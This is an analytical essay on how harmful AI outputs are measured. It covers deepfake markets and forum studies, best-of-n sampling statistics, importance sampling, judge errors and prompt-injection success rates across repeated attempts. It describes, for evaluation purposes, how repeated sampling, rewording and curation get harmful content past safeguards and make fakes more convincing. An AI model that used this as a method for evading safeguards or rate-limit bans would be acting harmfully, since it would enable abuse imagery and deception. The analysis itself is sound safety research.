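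A site's rules affect who appears to be at risk. Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of the items on 4chan depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, and they interpret this as a shift towards ordinary victims. Newer tools need only a single photograph, so some of the difference probably does reflect such a shift. But MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities and the 4chan board doesn't, so much of the difference could come from where researchers looked. Images of non-celebrities also rarely left the thread where they first appeared, whereas images of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. A sample from more public places would therefore show mostly celebrities.

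The trade has also reached ordinary freelance sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-generated sexual content on one of them, and about three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. In the mixture formula, the share of people who run an unguarded model can therefore be tiny while the model's share of harmful outputs is large, because one person who runs it can serve hundreds of others.

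### The case for friction

The two-model example counts only the harmful outputs that get past the guarded model's safeguards, not the ones they stop, so it doesn't show that safeguards on popular products hardly matter.

Suppose the guarded model also refuses 10,000 requests that it would have fulfilled without safeguards, and let s be the fraction of those that people then get fulfilled by another tool. The safeguards prevent 10,000 × (1 − s) harmful outputs. If all of the requests are fulfilled elsewhere, the safeguards prevent none. If only one in ten is, they prevent 9,000, almost as many as the unguarded model produces. The developer can't measure s in its own evaluation because it can't see what people do after they leave.

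Some evidence suggests that s is well below 1 for casual users. Finding another tool takes time and often money, and on 4chan more than three quarters of requests apparently went unanswered. When Grok removed nearly all of these obstacles, it posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, although people might otherwise have made some of them elsewhere.

Other users are more persistent. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes public humiliation as a common motive, with people posting the images openly to do as much damage as possible. Someone with a particular victim in mind is less likely to give up after one refusal than someone joining a craze, and more likely to publish the result. Even if few people switch models, those who do may account for a disproportionate share of the public harm.

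Many people also sought out dedicated tools before Grok's surge. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudification websites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. One of them had more than twice its average monthly traffic from the preceding winter and spring. Visits don't measure how many images the sites produced.

### A new law and a closed website

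Closures have failed to end this activity before. MrDeepFakes started a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. When MrDeepFakes closed in 2025, researchers could measure what happened afterward.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a report. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as one and tracks activity on 4chan and two other forums, which it calls Websites A and B, from November 2024 to September 2025.

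They used a method called synthetic control. For each forum section devoted to fake or AI-generated sexual images, they weighted the forum's other pornographic sections so that their average activity closely matched that section's activity before the events. The estimated effect was the difference between the section and this average after the events. To judge whether chance could explain a difference, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted that one, and checked how unusual the real result was.

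| Forum section | Weekly measure | Average difference after the events | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
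| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Nothing in the table suggests that activity on these forums fell because of the law or the closure. The last two rows are consistent with chance, and the other five all show increases. The p-value for 4chan is 0.100, the lowest possible with only ten sections to compare.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved activity from one place to another. That is plausible, but their data can't rule out other explanations. AI tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI sections but had little effect on the ordinary pornography they were compared with. On Website A the rise began in mid-March, before either event and around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess their risks of illegal content. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April. And the gains on three surviving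 forums don't measure the net effect, because they leave out the posts and views that disappeared with MrDeepFakes.

The study also tested the Act when it had barely begun to operate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the forums were taking material down. US authorities seized the domain names of two deepfake sites under the Act only in June 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). No comparable study has yet examined the effects of active enforcement.

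Removing the models has also had mixed results. Nearly all the sexual add-ons that 4chan users shared came from one archive, and 63% of the add-ons there had at some point been deleted from the site that first hosted them. This shows that deleted models can survive, but not how often, because models that had vanished completely could not be counted.

The forum data are similarly limited as a test of friction. People who post on these forums have already found a place to get what they want, so a study of them measures how the most committed users respond. The case for safeguards on popular products rests on people who give up before reaching a forum, and the data don't include them.

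## Drawing many outputs from one prompt

When a guarded model refuses a request, the user can send the same prompt again and hope for a different result, instead of looking for another model. Grok's public images on X are little help in studying this repeated sampling, because Grok apparently gave many users what they wanted on the first attempt. Repetition matters most for models that rarely produce harmful outputs, and a test with one output per prompt is least informative for those models.

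Repeating a prompt doesn't make any single output more likely to be harmful. If 1,000 users each draw 100 outputs, and each output has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs will be harmful, as a test would predict. But about 634 of the users will have at least one harmful output. If each of those users publishes one harmful output and nobody publishes anything else, the public will see only harmful outputs.

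### The chance of at least one harmful output

Let p be the prompt's elicitation probability for a harmful output. If the draws are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next, the probability that all n outputs are harmless is (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(at least one harmful output in n draws) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per draw (p) | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
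|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

When n is much smaller than 1/p, the probability is about n times p, so drawing ten times as many outputs makes the probability nearly ten times as high. It reaches about 63% at n = 1/p and soon approaches 100% as n increases further.

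Independence is a reasonable assumption when each attempt uses the same prompt, a new conversation, and a new seed. It is less reasonable when the user asks again in the same conversation, because the model's input then includes the earlier refusal. Rewording the prompt also changes p.

### Prompts with different probabilities

A test set contains many prompts, and p can differ from one to the next. The expected share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output in n draws is the average of the formula over the prompts:

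E[1 − (1 − p)^n]

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive both expressions in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The mean of p alone is not enough to calculate the average. It is 1% in each of the four test sets below.

| How p varies between prompts | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
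| One in ten has 5.5%, the rest 0.5% | 1% | 8.7% | 45% | 99% |
| One in ten has 10%, the rest 0% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred has 100%, the rest 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given mean p, the share of prompts with at least one harmful output is highest when every prompt has the same p and lowest when every prompt either always fails or never does. In the second case, the share stays equal to the mean however many outputs are drawn.

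In OpenAI's September test, 1.09% of prompts got an unsafe image past every check. If every prompt had that same chance, a user would need about 64 independent tries for a 50% chance of an unsafe image. If instead the same few prompts failed every time and the rest never did, 64 tries at each prompt would still produce unsafe images for only 1.09% of them. The published rate is compatible with both cases and anything in between, so it doesn't show how much retrying a prompt raises the risk.

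A tester could narrow the range with little extra testing by rerunning only the prompts that failed. Of these, 1% would fail again in the table's top row, 10% in the third row, and all of them in the bottom row. The tester would learn much less about prompts with a tiny p, because they hardly ever fail the first time.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured some of this variation by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model classified every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 responses. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable category. For 89% of the 112 prompts in that category, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same verdict, while none of the 15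 prompts about self-harm varied that much.

The models complied least often at the highest temperature (3.0% of the time), but verdicts on individual prompts also changed most from seed to seed at that temperature. Larsen suggests that the models may have been less coherent at that setting.

Twenty responses are also too few to show that a prompt is safe. A prompt that drew 20 refusals could still draw something other than a refusal almost 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the changed verdicts came from the judge rather than the model. Even at temperature zero, where responses should barely vary, 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict.

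With many draws, the prompts that matter most are those with a near-zero chance of producing a harmful output on any single draw. For any one prompt, the chance of having seen no harmful output shrinks by the same factor with every draw. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with data on AI models from several developers and 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Averaged over all the prompts, however, this chance usually shrank much more slowly, because the prompts most likely to produce harmful outputs did so early, leaving those that rarely did.

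Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is a prompt's chance of producing a harmful output on a single draw, then the share of prompts still without a harmful output after n draws eventually falls in proportion to n^(−b). A smaller b means more prompts are concentrated near zero and the share falls more slowly. With b = 0.3, ten times as many draws only halve the remaining share. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no such concentration near zero. Every prompt produced a harmful output within the number of attempts allowed, and the model's average success rate for these attempts rose much faster than the other models' rates.

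### Ten thousand draws per query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of repeated sampling on unaltered prompts. The researchers put each of 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They used the queries as written, without jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards).

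Each model first answered every query once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
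| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy results for the four safer models depend on very few answers, since 1.6% of 313 queries is five and 0.3% is one. A developer who saw only that column would have no basis for ranking Llama-3.1-8B against Qwen2.5-7B, and little basis for ranking either against Phi-4.

Which model looks safer depends on the number of draws per query. On a subset of 100 queries with 100 draws each, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 17% of the queries and Llama-3.1-8B to 11%. Angell and colleagues found that the order reversed after about 1,000 draws per query, and by 10,000 Llama's rate was ten percentage points higher. Qwen seems to have more queries that produce harmful answers fairly easily, and Llama more that produce one only once in several thousand draws.

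These figures also show how much p varies between queries. After 10,000 draws, 26% of Llama-3.1-8B's queries still had no harmful answer. If all the queries had shared the same p, the 11% rate after 100 draws would imply a p of about 0.12%, and practically every query would have had a harmful answer after 10,000. The comparison is approximate because the 100-draw figure comes from the smaller subset, but that can't explain so large a gap.

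The table exaggerates the effect of repetition because the two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of draws. A cleaner baseline would be one random draw at temperature 1. The 74% figure is the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer, so a query with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a query with 5,000. Many of the queries ask for advice or instructions, which a user would have more reason to act on than to publish. The experiment therefore measures whether repeated sampling can get a harmful answer from a model, but not what the public would see.

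Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every query, without trying to defeat any safeguard. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original wordings produced a harmful answer to 11% of the queries in 100 draws. With the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases, the share was 61%. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%.

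Those increases are larger than a user would see from rephrasing a question once, because the researchers estimated the probability for each of 25 wordings and used the worst one in the comparison. Still, a p measured for one wording is a poor guide to p for the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to forecast risk across queries that the models had not yet seen.

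### Measuring rare outputs with fewer draws

Drawing 10,000 outputs for each of 313 queries requires more than 3 million outputs per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed with importance sampling, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produced harmful outputs more often, and then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate of harmful outputs.

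Let t(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and u(x) the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. After k draws x(1), …, x(k) from the less safe version, the estimate is

estimated p = (1/k) Σ h(x(i)) × t(x(i))/u(x(i))

where the sum runs over the k draws.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the less safe version once in five, and that each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the less safe version. Five hundred draws from the original would probably include no harmful answers, so the tester would learn only that the rate is low. Five hundred draws from the less safe version would include about 100. Weighting each of these by 1/2,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's correct rate.

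The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe version can produce every output that the original can. Its precision depends on how similar the two versions are. If the less safe version rarely produces a particular harmful answer that the original produces more often, that answer will seldom appear in the sample but will have a very large weight when it does, so the estimate will vary widely between samples. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the queries to choose a version that was less safe but still close to the original.

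The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. The reduction in samples was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

The benchmark for these comparisons was imprecise, because ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which brute force had found no harmful answer, so the comparisons don't test the method on the rarest outputs. Calculating the weights requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial products lack. The published results cover only small models that answer a single message without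 reasoning first.

A different approach is to draw a moderate number of outputs from the original model and extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution across prompts, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large n, the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful output is then approximately

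1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter α plays the same part as b in the result of Schaeffer and colleagues. If half the prompts are still clean after 100 draws, an α of 0.3 implies that about 25% will be clean after 1,000, whereas an α of 0.1 implies about 40%.

With 100 draws per query, Feng and colleagues predicted the share at 1,000 draws with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also compared two attack methods on the same model and found a reversal like the one between Llama and Qwen. The method that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

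The accuracy of this method depends on the assumed curve. One hundred draws are too few to distinguish a prompt with a p of one in a million from a prompt that never fails, so estimates for such prompts come from the curve rather than the data. The fitted values also come from one set of prompts, one judge and one way of asking, and Feng and colleagues warn that predictions may change if any of these do.

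### Results by number of attempts

Some developers already publish results for different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction. The figures are useful for checking how risk grows with repeated attempts. They aren't evidence about what the public sees, because a successful attack may leak data or spend money but doesn't publish anything to an audience.

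Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, describes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan with results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers from Anthropic's launch chart. The last two columns below show the rates the independence formula predicts from the single-attempt rate, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success.

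| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Predicted for 10 | Predicted for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99% |

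All five models did better than the formula predicts, and the gap for Opus 4.5 widened from about 4 points at 10 attempts to 36 at 100. One would expect this if some targets were much harder to break than others. Even so, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose more than thirteenfold between 1 and 100 attempts.

However, these attempts were not repeated draws from one prompt. The attacks came from a large pool written by human experts, so they may well have differed between attempts, and Willison reads the ten attempts as ten different attacks. He also concludes that single attempts at prompt injection still work one time in twenty, which is too general. Gray Swan had picked attacks that already worked on several models, so the 4.7% rate applies to unusually effective attacks.

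For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The formula predicts about 3%, but the prediction could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7% because the 0.2% is rounded, so the shortfall is small. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% within 15, against a prediction of 38%. Anthropic had retired the older benchmark because its models scored too well on it to be told apart. The drop from 63% to 2.0% therefore reflects the change of test and the smaller number of attempts, as well as any improvement in the model.

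The Opus 5 card also reports results from attackers that refine their attacks as they go. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded, so readers can see how results vary between scenarios. The figures below are for Opus 5 with reasoning mode on and no additional safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if every attempt had the same chance |
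|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 of 129 |

The average success rate of 0.54% for computer use corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all of them in one of the fourteen scenarios. In that scenario 7.5% of the attempts succeeded, while none of the 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen did. Coding has almost the same average, but its successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, so an attacker making 200 attempts on a randomly chosen target would have been over four times as likely to succeed as in computer use.

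An earlier model shows the same pattern at a much higher rate. VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt.

### Mistakes by the judge

No one can read 3 million answers, so experiments on this scale depend on an automated judge, and drawing more outputs gives both the model and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. If those errors are independent, 10,000 draws per query would lead the judge to flag at least one output for 63% of the queries. This is close to the 63.9% that Angell and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B.

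*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 outputs, some from attacks that drew up to 10,000 outputs per query. It concludes that the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average, and that heavy sampling inflates apparent success rates because false positives accumulate. The conclusion applies to difficult cases. To save effort, the team had people label only outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the many plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. Angell and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, but with a higher threshold.

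The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how much of the effect could come from errors by the judge. With 10,000 answers drawn per query, the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for only 17.9% of Olmo's queries. If all of those flags were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the queries, the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers would be about 2 in 100,000. At the same error rate, at least 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's queries would still have a truly harmful answer, down from the reported 74%. For Phi-4, the figure could fall from 27% to 11%. These corrections assume that the judge is equally reliable on every model, which is doubtful because differences in style between models can mislead judges.

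As one remedy for false positives, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends counting a query as a failure only if several of its outputs are flagged. With 10,000 draws and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the share of perfectly safe queries that fail by mistake drops quickly as the required number of flags rises.

| Flagged outputs required | Safe queries wrongly counted as failures |
|---|---|
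| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

But the stricter rule would also discard queries with a true p of one in 10,000 at exactly the same rate. Counting flags can't separate a real behaviour from a judge's error when the two are equally rare. People can tell them apart by checking the flagged outputs, which is practical for rare behaviours because each query produces few flags.

In human checks of 400 flagged outputs, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected results from repeated sampling less than results from single outputs, because most of the successful runs contained several harmful outputs. The judge's errors matter most when a query's result depends on a single flag among thousands of draws.

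### Limits on the number of attempts

Few users of a commercial product could send the same harmful request 10,000 times. Companies limit the number of requests per account and suspend accounts that keep breaking the rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because its harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be detected.

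Suppose that each attempt has a probability d of getting the user banned, independently of whether it succeeds. The chance of getting at least one harmful output before or at the moment of the ban is

p / (p + d − pd)

With d = 1%, a user has about a 1% chance of success if p is 0.01%, a 50% chance if p is 1% and a 92% chance if p is 10%. Bans therefore protect well against outputs that take thousands of draws to find, but very little against those that take ten. These figures are too low for determined people, who can open new accounts and try again.

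No such limit applies to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, where the number of draws depends only on time and computing power. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested are open-weight, so 10,000 attempts is realistic for them. Even so, someone who wants harmful outputs may find it quicker to switch to a variant with weaker safeguards than to wait for one answer in several thousand.

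Limits on accounts also don't cap the total number of draws across all users. If people send a model a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, they will receive one such output a day on average, even if nobody asks twice. But someone who receives it by accident is much less likely to publish it than someone who made a hundred attempts to get it, so two harmful outputs with the same p can have very different selection weights.

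## Picking the most convincing output

Someone who tries a prompt a hundred times often gets several usable outputs and has to choose one. The probability of getting at least one harmful output doesn't account for this choice, because it treats all harmful outputs as equal. If a model produces a fake photograph of a politician whenever a user asks for one, that probability is 100% after one attempt, but more attempts can still produce a more convincing fake. The first picture may show a hand with six fingers, while the tenth may look real enough for a newspaper to print.

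A judge that labels outputs only as harmful or harmless would give those two pictures the same score. But the harm from deception and persuasion depends on how convincing the output is, and the person who publishes it may have chosen the best of many.

When a model complies only some of the time, the user has fewer outputs to choose from. If each of 100 attempts has a 5% chance of producing a harmful output, the user will get about five harmful outputs and can publish only the best of those, instead of the best of 100.

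### How much the best of n gains

Best-of-n means keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs, by a person's or a program's judgement. Let x stand for an output's score, f(x) for the density of scores among generated outputs, and F(x) for the share of outputs that score below x. An output with score x wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F(x)^(n−1). That probability is the output's selection weight. On average one output in n gets published, so dividing by 1/n gives the density of scores among published outputs:

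q(x) = n F(x)^(n−1) f(x)

An output's chance of being picked rises steeply with its score. When the highest-scoring of 12 outputs is picked, one with a median score has about a 1 in 2,000 chance, while one at the 95th percentile has a 57% chance.

| Outputs to choose from (n) | Average rank of the best one | Average gain over a typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th percentile | 0.6 standard deviations |
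| 4 | 80th percentile | 1.0 |
| 12 | 92nd percentile | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99th percentile | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.9th percentile | 3.2 |

The middle column is n/(n + 1), which holds for any continuous distribution of scores. The last column assumes that quality is normally distributed. Returns diminish quickly, since increasing the number of outputs 250-fold, from 4 to 1,000, only about triples the gain.

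The table also assumes a perfect picker. Real pickers make mistakes, and if their scores and the true quality are jointly normal, the average gain is

r × σ × e(n)

where r is the correlation between the picker's scores and true quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality among outputs to the same prompt, and e(n) is the last column of the table. A program with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 1,000 outputs to match what a perfect judge achieves with 12. If σ is small, because the model's outputs are all about equally good, even a perfect judge with plenty of outputs gains little.

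Picking the most convincing output also changes traits nobody was picking for. If the more persuasive answers tend to be less accurate, choosing the most persuasive one lowers accuracy on average.

### Curated images against uncurated ones

The best measurement of how curation affects images comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), which used a public website where visitors guessed whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers collected 149 real photographs and generated more than 3,000 images of similar scenes with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 of the generated images that did not look artificial at first glance. The website collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people between February and August 2024.

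In the main phase, visitors recognised the AI images 76% of the time and the photographs 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detection rates for individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, with lower rates indicating more convincing fakes.

For the second phase, the team took 39 of the curated images, spread over the range of detection rates, and ran each one's prompt at least 11 more times with the same tool. This time they kept every output, for a total of 482 uncurated images, and collected 83,577 answers from 3,787 people. One curated Stable Diffusion image had a detection rate of 37%. Among the 12 new images from its prompt, the rate was 42% for the most convincing, 59% for the middle one and 83% for the least convincing.

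| Curated image compared with | How often the curated image was more convincing |
|---|---|
| Each new image from its prompt | 408 of 482 (just over 84%) |
| The average of the new images | 35 of 39 |
| The best of the new images | 18 of 39 |

These results allow a rough estimate of how selective the team was, though Kamali and colleagues do not make this calculation. If a curated image is the best of n draws, and someone makes one more draw from the same prompt, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the best. The curated image therefore beats the new one with probability n/(n + 1), which equals 0.84 when n is about 5. By the same reasoning, it beats the best of 12 new images with probability n/(n + 12), which equals 18/39, or 0.46, when n is about 10. By the team's own numbers, it kept roughly one image in seven, which is between these two estimates.

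The estimates of 5 and 10 are compatible. With only 39 prompts, the true rate behind 18 wins could be from about 30% to 63%, which corresponds to an n of 5 to 20. Both estimates assume that the team picked one winner per prompt from independent draws and that its idea of realism matched the visitors'. Neither assumption is quite true. The team also wanted a variety of visible flaws in the collection, so it sometimes passed over the most realistic image. The old and new images were also shown to different visitors in different months, so some of the difference between the images could come from the audience.

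The comparison leaves out another part of the human contribution, because the new images reused prompts that the team had refined by trial and error before settling on the final images. Wording mattered a good deal, with a correlation of 0.53 between a curated image's detection rate and the average rate for new images from the same prompt. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American faculty member tended to give convincing results, while one for a Persian astronaut posing with her husband and two toddlers tended to give obvious fakes.

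### Why the largest gain is too large

Kamali and colleagues also report the gain from curation, which is how many percentage points lower the detection rate was for the curated image than for new images from its prompt. The gain was 31 points for the most deceptive curated images and only 4 for the least deceptive. Much of that pattern would appear even if the team had picked its images at random, so it doesn't by itself show that curation matters most for the best fakes.

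The reason is regression to the mean. An image in the most deceptive group got there partly through a good prompt and partly through luck. New images from the same prompt are usually less lucky, so they are easier to detect on average. Similarly, an image that nearly everyone recognised as AI-generated was partly unlucky, so new images from its prompt should be harder to detect.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. It assumes that the average detection rate is 76% and that half of any image's distance from that average comes from its prompt, which is close to what the correlation of 0.53 suggests. An image with a rate of 40% is 36 points below average, so new images from its prompt should be 18 points below, at 58%. This looks like an 18-point gain from picking, although nobody has picked anything.

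| Detection rate of the curated image | Reported gain (points) | Gain expected with random picking (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| 50% to 60% | 23 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 60% to 70% | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 70% to 80% | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Over 80% | 4 | −4.5 | 8.5 |

The third column uses the midpoint of each group, with 85% for the last group. The differences average about 9 points and show no strong trend, so the results are consistent with a fairly constant benefit from curation plus regression to the mean. The model is crude and the groups are small, so the true benefit could be larger for the most deceptive images. The last row is good evidence that curation had some effect, because random picking should have produced a negative gain there and the reported gain was positive.

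If the average benefit were 9 points, visitors who caught 76% of the curated images would have caught about 85% of ordinary ones. The team reports gains of 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly.

Detection studies that use only curated images don't measure how well people detect uncurated ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on real photographs and carefully curated Midjourney portraits, and they were right 54% of the time. The title fairly summarizes how people did on deliberately difficult cases, but we don't know how they would have done on whatever Midjourney produced first. Kamali and colleagues found that visitors with unlimited time did no better than chance on 17% of AI images. Those images were also curated, so the share among raw outputs was probably lower.

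Kamali and colleagues used generators from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Repeating the second phase of their study with a current model would show whether curation still makes as much difference, but nobody appears to have published this test.

### Propaganda articles

The older experiments with text measured persuasion as well as detection. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six articles published by covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write three articles. They gave it a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the main claim of each article, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted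 civilians. Each person read articles on two of the topics and served as a control for the other four.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three per topic from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

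The two discarded articles did not make the intended claim. If all 18 articles count equally, those two must have averaged about 27%, barely more than the control group, for their removal to raise the average from 43.5% to 45.6%. Most of GPT-3's articles were therefore already close to the original, and this light curation, which required one person to read 18 short articles, worked by removing failures.

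Editing the prompt raised agreement slightly more than discarding the failed outputs did. Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-3 a clearly written version of the claim and corrected the English in the example articles, which brought agreement to within a point of the level the original propaganda produced.

The 52.7% depends partly on luck, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey's own results to identify the best article on each topic. If readers were spread evenly over the original and six GPT-3 articles on each topic, each article had about 390 readers and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three equally persuasive articles would then appear about 2 points better than average. Luck could therefore explain up to 2 of the 6.3 points between the last two rows, and probably less, because the articles did differ. A bigger difficulty is that a propagandist wouldn't have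 the survey results beforehand. Unless they paid for a test audience, they would have to rely on their own judgment, which would gain them less.

### Poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, compared hand-picked AI poems with randomly drawn ones. They gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the first two lines of poems by Maya Angelou, Hermann Hesse and other professionals, and had it continue the poems. From each batch of outputs, they chose the best poem by consensus and drew another at random. 185 people saw ten pairs, each with a professional's poem and one of GPT-2's, and could earn €0.50 for identifying which was which.

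People were right 6.55 times out of 10 with the random poems but only 5.37 times with the picked poems, which is not significantly better than guessing. Picking removed about three quarters of their advantage over chance. The picked poems may still have been detectable, since a true score of up to about 5.8 would also fit the data.

Picking had less effect on how much people liked the poems. A separate group of 384 people chose the professional's poem an average of 6.69 times out of 10 against random GPT-2 poems and 6.23 times against picked ones. Finding a poem without obvious machine errors seems to have been easier than finding one that could compete with Angelou.

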